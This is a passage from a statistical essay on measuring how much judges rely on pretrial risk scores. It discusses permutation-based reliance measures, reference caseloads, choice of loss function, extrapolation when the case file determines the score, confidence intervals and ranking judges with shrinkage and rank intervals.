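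Direct standardisation fixes this by applying each hospital's death rates to one reference mix of patients. Both hospitals then score 100. The equivalent for judges is to estimate each judge's decision function, then draw the real scores, the shuffled scores and the files from one reference caseload, such as all the cases in the court. With equal caseloads, Judge G would rank above Judge H.

This matters more when caseloads differ more. When Pouw and colleagues recalculated the scores of 61 Dutch hospitals using the average mix of urgent and non-urgent patients, the scores changed by between −2.6% and 5.5%, and the top five and bottom five stayed the same. Judges who are randomly assigned cases from one list should have similar caseloads. The risk is greater when one judge sits in a specialised court, or when the comparison is between counties.

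A reference caseload only works if every judge has handled every kind of case in it. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals, one of which treats no children. That hospital's death rates for adults and elderly patients are 20% higher than the other's. But the formula adds nothing to its rate for the missing children, so its standardised rate is 12 deaths per 100 admissions against the other's 15, and it appears to be 20% better. Rescaling the remaining weights makes it look 7% worse, which is the right direction but still understates the difference. All of 146 real English hospitals had some empty categories.

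Their solution is to replace the many patient characteristics with a single predicted risk and standardise across about ten bands of that risk. In the English data, the hospital rankings based on ten bands and on 25 bands had a correlation of 0.998. The method is exact only if everyone in a band has the same risk.

An analyst could adapt this to judges by using each defendant's file to predict how likely an average judge would be to release them, then grouping the files into ten bands by that likelihood. But measuring reliance also requires the score to vary within each band. Dividing the scores into ten bands as well would create 100 combinations, so a judge with 1,000 cases would average ten per combination and probably have none in many of them. The bands could also mislead if judges respond to the file differently. A judge who cares only about the charge would need different groupings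 from one who cares only about missed court dates.

When judges respond unevenly to the score, the choice of reference caseload alone can determine which judge ranks as more reliant. Suppose Judge G releases 90% of low scorers and 60% of everyone else, while Judge H releases 20% of high scorers and 60% of everyone else. In a reference caseload with 50% low, 40% medium and 10% high scores, reliance above baseline is 0.045 for G and 0.029 for H. With 10% low, 40% medium and 50% high scores, it is 0.016 for G and 0.080 for H.

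Standardised figures estimate how much each judge would rely on the score if they all had the same cases. A court that wants to know where a faulty score has affected the most decisions should instead use figures based on the judges' actual caseloads.

### Different loss functions

Even when judges have identical caseloads, two reasonable loss functions can give different rankings of who relies more. Suppose again that the file contains only a score, which is favourable half the time and unfavourable the other half. Judge U releases 50% of defendants with unfavourable scores and 70% of those with favourable ones. Judge V, who hears more serious charges, releases 1% and 15% respectively.

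Under squared loss, reliance above baseline is 0.020 for Judge U and 0.010 for Judge V. Under cross-entropy, it is 0.042 nats for U and 0.100 nats for V (0.061 and 0.144 bits). The order reverses because V's change of 14 percentage points is smaller than U's 20 but is close to 0%, where cross-entropy gives changes more weight. A favourable score multiplies the odds of release by about 2.3 for U and about 17 for V.

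Both loss functions are valid, because they belong to an infinite family for which the true average is always the best guess. In *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions*, Fissler and Pesenti (2022) study a related measure, the proportion by which information reduces the error of the best guess, and warn that it can rank variables differently under different valid loss functions. In one of their examples, where the aim is to predict the 90th percentile of an outcome, one loss function gives two of the variables sensitivities of 0.45 and 0.19, and another gives the same two 0.32 and 0.50. When the aim is to predict the average instead, every valid loss function ranks the variables in that example in the same order.

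They recommend Murphy diagrams, which plot results for a set of simple losses, to check whether a ranking depends on the loss function. For yes-or-no decisions, each simple loss has a threshold, θ, between 0 and 1. The observer guesses "release" if the estimated probability of release is above θ and "detain" otherwise. A wrong guess of "release" gives a loss of θ, and a wrong guess of "detain" gives a loss of 1 − θ. Apart from some technical exceptions, every loss in the family is a weighted mixture of these simple losses, and reliance above baseline under that loss is the same mixture of the simple results. A judge who ranks higher than another at every threshold therefore ranks higher under every loss in the family.

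Neither Judge U nor Judge V ranks at least as high as the other at every threshold. Shuffling the score changes the observer's guess only if the threshold lies between a judge's two release rates. There, r − b is a quarter of the gap between the rates, and elsewhere it is zero. It is therefore 0.05 for Judge U at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.035 for Judge V at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.15. Squared loss weights all thresholds equally, which ranks U higher. Cross-entropy weights each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is large near 0 and 1, so it ranks V higher. If V's rates were 50% and 60% instead, U would rank at least as high at every threshold, and the choice between these losses would not affect the ranking.

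*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced Murphy diagrams for comparing forecasts. It applied them to a group of probability forecasters and found that only some pairs ranked in the same order under every proper scoring rule. The same is likely true of judges, especially in courts that release or detain nearly everyone. The *Permutation feature importance* page in the documentation for the software library scikit-learn also warns that the choice of metric can be critical when one outcome is much more common than the other.

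### Units and weights

Proposition 10 allows each judge to have a different loss function, but that judge's r and b must both use it. This matters when a court gives some judges more weight than others. Suppose Judges A, B and C hear 2,000, 500 and 1,000 cases a year, and the group loss is the sum of the errors in all of them. The ranking then depends on r − b multiplied by the number of cases, which is 60 for A, 25 for B and 40 for C. This puts the judges in the order A, C, B, whereas r − b per case puts them in the order B, C, A. An analyst who used the per-case values for the court's yearly total would therefore rank B first instead of A.

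Units have the same effect as weights. Recording bail amounts in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies both r and b by a million under squared loss. Analysts can easily avoid mixing dollars and thousands, but there is no obvious common unit for comparing a judge who sets bail amounts with one who only releases or detains. The ratio r/b avoids this problem, which is the best argument in its favour.

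Fisher and colleagues also mention dividing r − b by the variance of the decisions. This removes the units and is less fragile than dividing by b, because the variance of a judge's decisions is close to zero only if she makes almost the same decision in every case. Fissler and Pesenti generalise the idea by dividing by the error of the best guess made without any information, and identify the losses for which the result doesn't depend on the units. The result can still depend on other transformations. In one of their examples, a variable accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of an outcome but only 27% of the variance in the outcome itself, so analysing bail could lead to different conclusions from analysing its logarithm.

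Dividing by the variance of the decisions is also a choice of weights, and it can change a ranking that did not depend on units. The variance is 0.24 for Judge U and 0.074 for Judge V. Dividing by it changes U's value from 0.020 to 0.08 and V's from 0.010 to 0.13, so V moves ahead of U even under squared loss.

### Panels that decide by majority

The proposition fails if the group loss is not a sum. Bail judges usually sit alone, so adding up their errors makes sense, but an appeal court may sit in panels of three, where only the majority's decision takes effect. The group loss for such a panel could be 1 if the guesses imply the wrong majority and 0 otherwise.

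Judges M, N and P sit together and see the same score, which is favourable half the time, whatever is in the file. In 90% of files, M and N ignore the score and always agree with each other, while P votes for release only if the score is favourable. In the other 10%, M and N vote for release only if the score is favourable, and P always votes for detention. Reliance above baseline under squared loss is 0.45 for P and 0.05 for M.

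With real scores, the observer always predicts the majority correctly, so the group's baseline is zero. Shuffling P's score never changes the predicted majority, because M and N agree on every file, so P's cross-distribution reliance is also zero. M uses his score in 10% of files. In those files, shuffling it changes the predicted majority only if the real score is favourable and the shuffled one is not, which happens a quarter of the time. M's cross-distribution reliance is therefore 0.025. This measure ranks M above P, although P is nine times as reliant as M by the individual measure.

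P's rank also depends on who else is on the panel. If a new colleague replaced N and voted against M in the 90% of files where P follows the score, P would cast the deciding vote in all of them, and his cross-distribution reliance would rise from zero to 0.45. To calculate this, an analyst needs to know which judges sat together on each case and how each voted. The majority-based measure is appropriate for estimating how far errors in the score affect the panel's rulings. The difference r − b is more useful for deciding which judge needs training in how to use the score, because P would rely on the score just as much if he sat on a different panel.

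## What decisions and predictions alone cannot identify

The simplest record of a judge's work lists only a score and a decision for each case. With no case information, the decision function is the average decision at each score, f(s) = E[D | S = s], and under squared loss

r − b = E[(f(S) − f(S′))²] = 2Var(f(S)).

This number measures association. It is high when the judge's release rate varies a lot with the score, whatever the reason.

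### Agreement without influence

In the earlier two-score example, the judge released 80% of defendants with favourable scores and 20% of those with unfavourable ones, which gave a reliance above baseline of 0.18. Suppose the tool gives a favourable score to everyone who has never missed a court date and an unfavourable score to everyone else. A judge in another county, which doesn't use the tool, releases 80% of defendants who have never missed a date and 20% of the rest. If a researcher later calculates the scores for this judge's cases, her measured reliance above baseline is also 0.18, although she has never seen a score.

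Data from the Dane County trial show how large this effect can be. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse cases in which chance decided whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool. It recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. The researchers know the recommendation even in cases where the judge did not see it. In those cases, the judge's decision still matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time, compared with 75.5% when the judge saw it.

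In the cases without the tool, the judge granted a signature bond to 85% of defendants for whom the PSA recommended one and to 57% of the others, so the association, 2Var(f(S)), is 0.038. In the cases with the tool, the rates were 89% and 48%, and the association is 0.074. About half of the 0.074 appears even when the judge can't see the recommendation, but an analyst who had only the cases with the tool might attribute all of it to the tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the effect of a recommendation as a comparison between decisions made with and without it.

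Pairs of scores and decisions can also hide influence. In the earlier example where a favourable score helped young defendants and hurt older ones by the same amount, r − b was 0.045. If the record leaves out age, the release rate is the same at both scores and r − b falls to zero.

### When the file determines the score

Adding case information should help, but there is no overlap if the tool calculates the score from that information by a fixed rule. The PSA is such a tool. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes how it turns nine recorded factors into scores. For the risk of failing to appear, a pending charge adds 1 point, a prior conviction adds 1, and a single missed court date in the past two years adds 2. A defendant with all three has 4 points, which the tool converts to a score of 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. Another fixed rule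 turns the scores into a recommendation, so a given case has zero probability of receiving a different one.

Shuffling then pairs files with scores they could never have, such as a spotless record with a score of 6. The decision function is undefined for these pairs, a problem Vebman avoids by assuming overlap.

Suppose half of defendants have a clean record and a favourable score, and the other half have a blemished record and an unfavourable score. A judge releases 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. At least three kinds of judge would produce these figures.

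| What the judge uses | Release rate, clean record and unfavourable score | Release rate, blemished record and favourable score | r − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Only the record | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The judges differ only in the two middle columns, which describe defendants who don't exist. More data of the same kind would not help. If the tool calculates the score by a formula g, so that S = g(X), then the functions

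f(s, x) and f(s, x) + c(s − g(x))

agree in every real case, because the bracket is always zero. Yet each value of c implies a different response to the score. The only limit is that release rates must stay between 0 and 1. In the example, this limit leaves r − b anywhere between 0 and 0.32.

Vebman suggests reporting bounds on r when the data don't determine f. His method takes the lowest and highest possible values of f for each combination, then uses whichever gives the smaller loss for the lower bound and the larger loss for the upper bound. Here the bounds are 0.08 and 0.58, but r can only be between 0.16, the baseline, and 0.48. The bounds are too wide because the method chooses the best or worst guess separately for released and detained defendants, while a decision function gives the same guess for everyone with the same score and file. Both ranges are valid, but both are too wide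 to distinguish a judge who copies the score from one who ignores it.

### The extrapolation criticism

An analyst may not notice the problem, because a fitted model returns a prediction for any combination of inputs. Hooker and Mentch showed in simulations that shuffling can exaggerate the importance of correlated variables, and explained why. They trained random forests on 200 cases with two features that had a correlation of 0.9, only the first of which affected the outcome. Where there were data, the forests' predictions followed the first feature. But almost no cases had one feature high and the other low. For those combinations, each tree used an average from one of the nearest regions with data, and in some trees that region matched on the irrelevant feature. Shuffling the irrelevant feature therefore changed the predictions. Neural networks' predictions for such combinations varied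 widely from one trained network to the next.

The same error could occur in a forest fitted to a judge's decisions, making her appear to rely on a score that she ignores. The choice of method can also change practical conclusions. In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important when they shuffled its values without retraining the model, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling.

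*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo, Rudin and others, gives a more extreme example from data on house values in Boston. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was 84. Restricting the shuffling to plausible combinations reduced the increase to 0.72. With inputs mixed from different houses, the model predicted about −1,000 for a house worth 8.8. A model that is highly accurate on real cases may therefore still make unreasonable predictions for shuffled ones.

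The random forest was the least affected model in the Boston data, whereas in Hooker and Mentch's simulations the problem affected forests but not linear models. Products of features probably explain the difference. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within the observed range, while a product of two features can become very large when unusual values of both are combined.

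*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds that, in a linear model without such products, correlation between the inputs doesn't distort the result of shuffling, which depends on the size of the variable's coefficient. An analyst who knows that the score has the same effect in every file could therefore extrapolate safely if the data are enough to estimate the coefficient. But the data lack the cases that would test whether the effect is the same, and when the file fixes the score exactly, even the coefficient may be impossible to estimate.

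The criticism is more serious for people than for algorithms. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, point out that we can compute an algorithm's response to any change of input directly, but have to estimate the average outcome in the real world from data. An algorithm will process a defendant with a spotless record and a score of 6, but a judge who saw this combination might suspect a clerical error and ignore the score. Her decision would then reveal little about how she treats scores that make sense.

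### Repairs that keep cases realistic

Most proposed fixes avoid unrealistic combinations of score and case file. They can correct serious errors when the score varies among similar defendants, but they fail in different ways when the file determines the score.

One fix is conditional model reliance, described earlier. When exact matches are rare, Fisher and colleagues exchange only the part of the score that the file doesn't predict. The Boston study found that this can still produce values outside the possible range. The study therefore converts each variable to a scale on which its distribution is bell-shaped, exchanges the unpredicted parts there, and converts the results back. The new cases then have the same distribution as the real ones if the data fit a Gaussian copula, a standard model of how variables depend on each other.

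As in the earlier bail example, this repair gives lower figures when variables are correlated. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the true conditional importance of each correlated variable is 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.167 when there is none, although the coefficients are the same. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises conditional shuffling for this kind of understatement. It adds that when there are many variables, the groups of "similar" cases have to be so broad that extrapolation can return. The understatement is greatest when the file determines the score, because all three judges in the table then get zero.

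*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for detecting when extrapolation may have inflated a variable's importance. In its simulations, the test flagged variables that depended on one another and did not flag independent ones. The test can show that ordinary shuffling is unsafe, but it can't supply the missing decisions.

Another approach uses knockoffs, or artificial copies of variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) builds each copy without using the outcome, and gives it the same statistical relationship to the other variables as the original has. If the original predicts the outcome much better than its copy, it probably contains information that the other variables lack. The method limits the expected share of false discoveries without assuming anything about how the outcome depends on the variables, but the analyst has to know how the variables are distributed.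 If the score is a function g(X) of the file, its knockoff must also equal g(X), because it must have the same relationship to the file. The score and its knockoff then predict the outcome equally well, so comparing them provides no information.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) restrict how far a variable can move. The analyst divides the range of scores into short intervals and changes each score only to the ends of its own interval. The Boston study built two measures on this design. In the simulation with correlated variables, the measure based on squared changes gave values and rankings far from the truth. The measure based on squared slopes gave the two correlated variables the same importance as the three others with equal coefficients. A slope need not shrink when the score and the file are correlated, which makes it attractive as a measure of reliance. But the smallest change in a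 PSA score is one whole point, and each file has only one score. Even for a continuous score, the slope would include the arbitrary constant c.

Hooker and Mentch also suggest removing the variable and refitting the model. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend a version of this method as the simplest and most reliable, but they acknowledge that its basic form gives zero under perfect dependence, even for a variable with a strong effect. They also study a measure of how important the variable would be if it were independent of the rest. When a score has the same effect in every file, that measure is proportional to r − b. Under perfect dependence, the quantity being estimated is still meaningful, but any confidence interval for it would be infinitely long. They prefer to say that the importance cannot be estimated, though they grant that this is a matter of opinion.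 That answer is better for a court, because a reported zero would look like evidence that the judge ignores the tool.

Mase and colleagues avoid impossible cases with a method called cohort Shapley, which compares only groups of real cases. It belongs to a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each variable with its average contribution across all possible sets of the others. Cohort Shapley can credit a variable the algorithm never used, which they consider an advantage when studying the role of race in COMPAS scores, but this is a defect for measuring reliance. In the table, a Shapley value based on explained variance would give half the credit to the score and half to the record for all three judges, including the one who never looks at the score.

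Verdinelli and Wasserman's suggestion to treat correlated variables as a group is more useful here. Shuffling the score together with the facts that determine it keeps each score with its own facts, and in the example this gives 0.18 for every judge. The result measures how much the judge uses the information that the score summarises, whether she gets it from the score or from the file. A court could use it to learn whether missed court dates affect release, but not whether buying the tool made any difference.

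### Information that only the judge sees

Judges also respond to things that no database records. *Man and machine* gives expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If remorse is unrelated to the score among defendants with the same file, it only adds to the baseline and leaves r − b unchanged.

The difference becomes misleading when the private information is related to the score. Suppose that favourable and unfavourable scores are equally common, that a favourable score raises the chance of release by 20 percentage points, and that remorse raises it by 40. If 70% of defendants with favourable scores show remorse, compared with 30% of the others, their release rates differ by

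0.20 + 0.40 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.36.

The analyst, who can't see remorse, gets an r − b of 0.065. The score's own effect accounts for only 0.02. If the percentages are reversed, so that remorse is more common among defendants with unfavourable scores, the gap in release rates is 0.04 and r − b is 0.0008.

Private information that favours the same defendants as the score therefore makes reliance look too high. Information that favours the other defendants makes it look too low, unless its contribution to the gap is more than twice the score's effect. In that case the gap reverses, and r − b is again too high. Overstatement seems more likely in bail cases, since the tool and the judge both assess signs of risk.

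The quantity r correctly describes how well the recorded variables predict the decisions, but it is an error to read it as the influence of the score. An analyst who has some idea of how much private information matters can still report a range for that influence. If private information contributes no more than 10 points to the 36-point gap, in either direction, the score's effect is between 26 and 46 points, which corresponds to an r − b between 0.034 and 0.106.

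The same arithmetic applies when the analyst leaves one of the tool's inputs out of X to create variation in the score. The omitted input acts as private information, and it is often strongly correlated with the score because the tool uses it. A causal interpretation requires both overlap and the absence of such hidden differences, so omitting the input creates overlap but violates the second condition. The exception is an input that the judge neither sees nor can infer, such as an item in a commercial database. The analyst can use score differences that come only from such an input to learn how she responds to the score, as long as those differences are unrelated to anything else she notices.

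### When reliance measures a causal effect

Random assignment of the score satisfies both conditions. Let a score be favourable with probability p, regardless of anything about the case, and let τ(x) be the score effect for cases with information x. Randomisation makes defendants with the two scores alike on average, so f(1, x) − f(0, x) = τ(x). A real score and a shuffled one differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When they differ, the average decision changes by τ(x) in one direction or the other. Therefore

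r − b = 2p(1 − p)E[τ(X)²].

This agrees with the earlier formula from Fisher and colleagues. Randomisation makes the formula's two averages of squared effects equal, which produces the factor of 2.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the score effect is +0.2 in half of cases and −0.2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, but r − b is 2 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02. Fisher and colleagues split each average into the squared mean effect, which is zero here, and the variance of the effect between types of case, which is 0.04. Their formula also gives 0.25 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.02. The square root of (r − b) / [2p(1 − p)] is a typical effect size, here 20 percentage points. For a randomised score with more than two values, r − b is the average squared effect of replacing one randomly drawn score with another.

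The Dane County trial suggests that a tool can make the same decision more common in some cases and less common in others. The judge granted signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the tool and 74.4% of cases with it, so providing it hardly changed the total. But where the tool recommended a signature bond, providing it made signature bonds about 3 percentage points more common, and where it recommended cash bail, about 8 points less common. Each difference is only about twice its standard error, so the sizes are uncertain. The trial randomised whether the judge received the PSA, not what it recommended, so these are effects of providing the whole assessment, and the 0.074 for the cases with the tool still has no causal meaning.

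When the score is random, leaving out case details can lower the true value of r − b but can't raise it, because the square of an average effect is never larger than the average of the squared effects. If the analyst can't tell the +0.2 cases from the −0.2 cases, the two effects average out and r − b is zero. If the analyst can partly separate them, r − b is between 0 and 0.02. In ordinary records, leaving out the same details could raise or lower r − b.

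## Estimating reliance from a record of decisions

Court records contain a judge's decisions but not her decision function, so an analyst has to estimate f before calculating r and b. If the data have enough overlap, the procedure for comparing judges is short:

1. For each judge, fit a model that predicts her decisions from the score and the file. Call it f̂, where the hat marks an estimate.
2. Take one of her cases, give it the score from another of her cases, and calculate the loss of the model's prediction. Do this for every pair of different cases. The average is r̂.
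3. Calculate the average loss when every case keeps its own score. This is b̂.
4. Subtract b̂ from r̂.
5. Compare the differences between judges, with the same loss function for all of them and, if their caseloads differ much, the same reference caseload.

For a judge with n cases, the two averages are

r̂ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(Dᵢ, f̂(Sⱼ, Xᵢ))

b̂ = 1/n × Σᵢ L(Dᵢ, f̂(Sᵢ, Xᵢ)).

Vebman and Fisher and colleagues use the same double sum. It leaves out the pairing of each case with itself, which would otherwise pull r̂ towards the baseline by (r − b)/n on average.

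A judge with 1,000 cases has 999,000 mismatched pairs, but many of them are duplicates if the tool reports only a few different scores. Vebman therefore groups the pairs by score. If n_c of the judge's cases have score c, then

r̂ = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_c (n_c − 1[Sᵢ = c]) L(Dᵢ, f̂(c, Xᵢ)),

where 1[Sᵢ = c] is 1 if case i has score c and 0 otherwise. The answer is identical, but the work falls from about n² predictions to n times the number of distinct scores. For scores shown as deciles, that is 10,000 predictions instead of 999,000. Grouping doesn't help when nearly every case has its own score. For that situation, Fisher and colleagues suggest cutting the record in half and exchanging scores between each case in one half and its counterpart in the other, which takes only n predictions but gives a noisier estimate.

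### When the model is fixed and when it is learned

Averages over pairs of cases are U-statistics, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s. If the analyst fixed f̂ in advance, for example by fitting it to earlier years, r̂ is correct on average and approximately normal in large samples. Its error also has a known probabilistic bound in samples of any size. For squared loss and 1,000 cases, r̂ has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.061 of its target. But as Vebman notes, the target is the error of f̂ after shuffling, not that of the judge's true decision function, so if the model is wrong, r̂ converges to the wrong number as cases are added.

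The bound of 0.061 is usually far too loose. The judge who releases 20% of defendants with unfavourable scores and 80% of those with favourable ones has a reliance above baseline of 0.18. With 1,000 cases and both rates known in advance, the standard error of r̂ − b̂ for this judge is about 0.008.

In practice the analyst learns the rates from the same record, and the standard error doubles to about 0.015. When two scores are equally common and nothing else is recorded, r̂ − b̂ is about half the product of two gaps in release rates, the gap f̂ predicts and the gap in the cases used for the calculation. Only the second gap varies by chance if f̂ is fixed, but both vary together if f̂ is learned from the same cases. A confidence interval calculated as if the learned model were fixed would therefore be half as wide as it should be. Resampling the cases and refitting the model each time (the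 bootstrap) includes the missing uncertainty.

Learning f̂ and evaluating it on the same cases also biases the estimate upwards. A judge might ignore a score with ten equally common values and release half of all defendants. In 200 cases, her release rates at the ten scores would still differ by chance. If f̂ records those rates, r̂ − b̂ will be about 0.023 on average, although the true value is zero. A judge whose release rate really differed by 21 percentage points between two equally common scores would have about the same value. More flexible models can increase the bias, since one that memorises every decision has a b̂ of zero even if the judge decides by tossing a coin.

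The usual solution is to fit the model to some cases and evaluate it on others. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, recommend cross-fitting whenever the analyst uses machine learning. The analyst divides the record into several parts, evaluates a model on each part after fitting it to the others, and averages the results. This uses every case for evaluation, but only with a model that was not fitted to that case.

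Splitting can produce negative estimates of a quantity that can't be negative under squared loss. If f̂ predicts that a favourable score raises the release rate by 4 points, but the held-out cases show a drop of 2 points, half the product of the gaps is −0.0004. For a judge who ignores the score, the two gaps have opposite signs about half the time. A badly specified model can also give negative values without splitting, because the proof that r ≥ b applies only to the true conditional average. Vebman obtains several negative values for Supreme Court Justices. Replacing negative estimates with zero brings back some of the upward bias, so averages across judges should include the negative values.

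Fisher and colleagues show that splitting the data isn't always necessary. They bound the largest error in estimated reliance over all models in a class, so the bound covers whichever model the analyst picks after seeing the data. The class must be simple enough for the number of cases, which is plausible for a regression with a few variables but not for a large neural network fitted to one judge's record.

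### A range over equally good models

Two models may predict a judge's decisions almost equally well but rely on the score to very different degrees. Fisher and colleagues measure this variation across a Rashomon set, which contains every model in a given class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. The analyst chooses the class, the reference model and the tolerance, ε. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

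For the judge with release rates of 20% and 80%, the best model has a squared loss of 0.16. Among models with a loss of up to 0.17, the predicted gap between the two rates ranges from 40 to 80 points. These models' reliance above baseline ranges from 0.12 to 0.24, so models with similar accuracy can differ by a factor of two in reliance.

The range is most informative when the file determines the score. In the earlier example with clean and blemished records, it runs from 0 to 0.32 even with ε set to zero, and fitting a single model would give only one number in that range. If the upper end of a range is low, no good model relies much on the score, and if the lower end is high, every good model relies on it.

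The range includes the judge's own reliance only if some model in the set relies on the score as much as she does. It also depends on ε, which the analyst has to choose, and it doesn't account for sampling error. Fisher and colleagues prove a version that accounts for this error by enlarging the tolerance and adding a margin at each end of the range. With 1,000 cases and losses between 0 and 1, the tolerance grows by about 0.09 for 95% confidence at each end. For this judge, the set would then include a model that ignores the score, whose loss is 0.25. They concede that such intervals are impractically wide and use the bootstrap in their own applications. Computing the range is feasible for linear regression and some kernel methods, but they describe it as an open problem for neural networks.

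### Confidence intervals and the problem at zero

Williamson and colleagues derive confidence intervals for a related quantity, the loss of predictive accuracy when the analyst removes a variable and refits the model. Their argument requires each model to be fitted to minimise the loss. Near a minimum, small errors in the model barely change its loss, so they don't affect the interval provided they shrink fast enough as the data grow. This argument doesn't apply to r, because f minimises the loss with real scores, not with shuffled ones.

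Their intervals are still useful for measuring reliance. Under squared loss, removing the score raises error by half of conditional reliance above baseline. An analyst can therefore double both ends of an interval for the rise in squared error to get an interval for conditional reliance above baseline. If the score is independent of the file, this is also an interval for ordinary r − b.

These intervals fail when the true value is zero, which is often the value of most interest. In the two-score case, r − b is half the square of the gap in release rates. If the true gap is 60 points and the analyst's estimate is 2 points too high, the result is 0.012 too high. If the true gap is zero, an error of 2 points in either direction makes the result 0.0002 too high. Near zero the errors are tiny and all in the same direction, so a normal approximation is wrong. *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy*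 (2026) studies this problem for any function whose derivative vanishes, including indirect effects through an intermediate variable. For permutation importance, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* reports that no fully valid test of whether the importance is zero exists and that an ordinary t-test gives too many false positives, especially when variables are highly correlated.

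Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating accuracy with the variable on one part of the data and accuracy without it on another. The two estimates then have independent errors that don't cancel, and their difference is approximately normal even if the variable adds nothing. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) apply the same idea to a measure that includes r − b as a special case. They divide each held-out part of the data in two, then calculate the loss with the replaced variable on one half and the ordinary loss on the other.

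The split test has much less statistical power than a direct comparison of release rates. If a judge with 1,000 cases releases one defendant in five, and a two-valued score is assigned at random, comparing her release rates at the two scores has a 50% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points. The split test needs a gap of about 22 points for the same chance. Wen and colleagues recover some power by combining evidence across many variables, but that helps little when an analyst is interested in one score.

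A better test for zero avoids estimating r − b. By Proposition 6, the analyst can use any valid test of whether the average decision depends on the score once the file is fixed. In a regression with the right form, the analyst can test the coefficient on the score. With flexible models, the analyst can redraw each score many times from its distribution among similar files and check whether the real scores predict decisions unusually well compared with the redrawn ones. Such randomisation tests can be valid in samples of any size if that distribution is known. Shuffling scores across the whole caseload cannot replace this redrawing, because it also destroys the relationship between score and file.

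*Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) proposes a procedure that starts with a randomisation test of whether reliance is zero. If the test doesn't reject zero, the procedure reports only zero. Otherwise, it reports an ordinary confidence interval. Its coverage is correct at zero and, with enough data, at any fixed positive value. But if a judge has decided 80 cases and relies modestly on the predictions, the test could easily fail to reject zero, and a court would then read "zero" when the record was just too short to detect the reliance.

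In large records, even a trivial dependence becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues suggest instead testing whether importance exceeds a threshold. A court that cares only about gaps of more than 10 percentage points between two equally common scores could set the threshold for r − b at 0.005.

Refitting a large neural network without the score can be slow. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) extends Williamson's framework to yes-or-no outcomes with an approximation that avoids full retraining. Few judges have records long enough to need such a network, but the method could help with models fitted to a whole court system.

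### Why a league table needs both shrinkage and rank intervals

Courts and journalists may want to rank judges by reliance, and sorting the estimates tends to put judges with short records at both ends of the list. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review a remedy called empirical Bayes shrinkage and mention the identification of biased bail judges as one use. The analyst first estimates how much the true values vary, by subtracting the part of the variation that the standard errors explain. Each estimate then moves towards the overall mean:

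shrunken value = μ + σ²/(σ² + SE²) × (estimate − μ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values and SE is the estimate's standard error. Noisy estimates move a long way and precise ones hardly move.

The noise can be substantial. In Hull and Kolesár's example of school effects on test scores in North Carolina, the average standard error was 43% of the spread in estimates for elementary schools, which had about 85 pupils per grade, and 23% for middle schools, which had about 240. Many judges' records contain no more cases than that.

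Shrinkage gives better estimates but doesn't show which differences are certain enough to report. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives each unit, such as a judge, a range of possible ranks. The analyst calculates confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs, making them wide enough to have a 95% probability of all containing the true differences. A judge's best possible rank is one more than the number of judges clearly above her. Her worst is the total number of judges minus the number clearly below her.

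Here are five imaginary judges, with μ = 0.040 and σ = 0.020 taken from a larger group of similar judges:

| Judge | Estimated r − b | Standard error | Shrunken value | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 1–5 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 1–4 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 2–5 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 3–5 |

Judge 1 has the highest estimate before shrinkage but falls below Judge 2 after it, because her record is short and an extreme value is therefore likely to be luck. Her possible ranks run from first to last. A table needs the shrunken values to show that Judge 2 is the best guess for the most reliant judge, and the rank ranges to show that Judge 1's second place is too uncertain to treat as a finding.

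Sorting by p-value instead would favour judges with long records, even if their reliance is modest. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) notes that empirical Bayes methods are less prone to this error and less likely to rank units with noisy estimates highly. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops ranges for ranks when samples are too small for the usual approximations, which would suit judges with few cases.

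When most rank ranges overlap, a few broad grades may reflect the evidence better than a full ranking. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) graded 97 US employers on racial bias in their responses to job applications. Using four grades limited the chance of ranking a random pair of firms in the wrong order to 5%, and the grades explained nearly half of the variation in bias.

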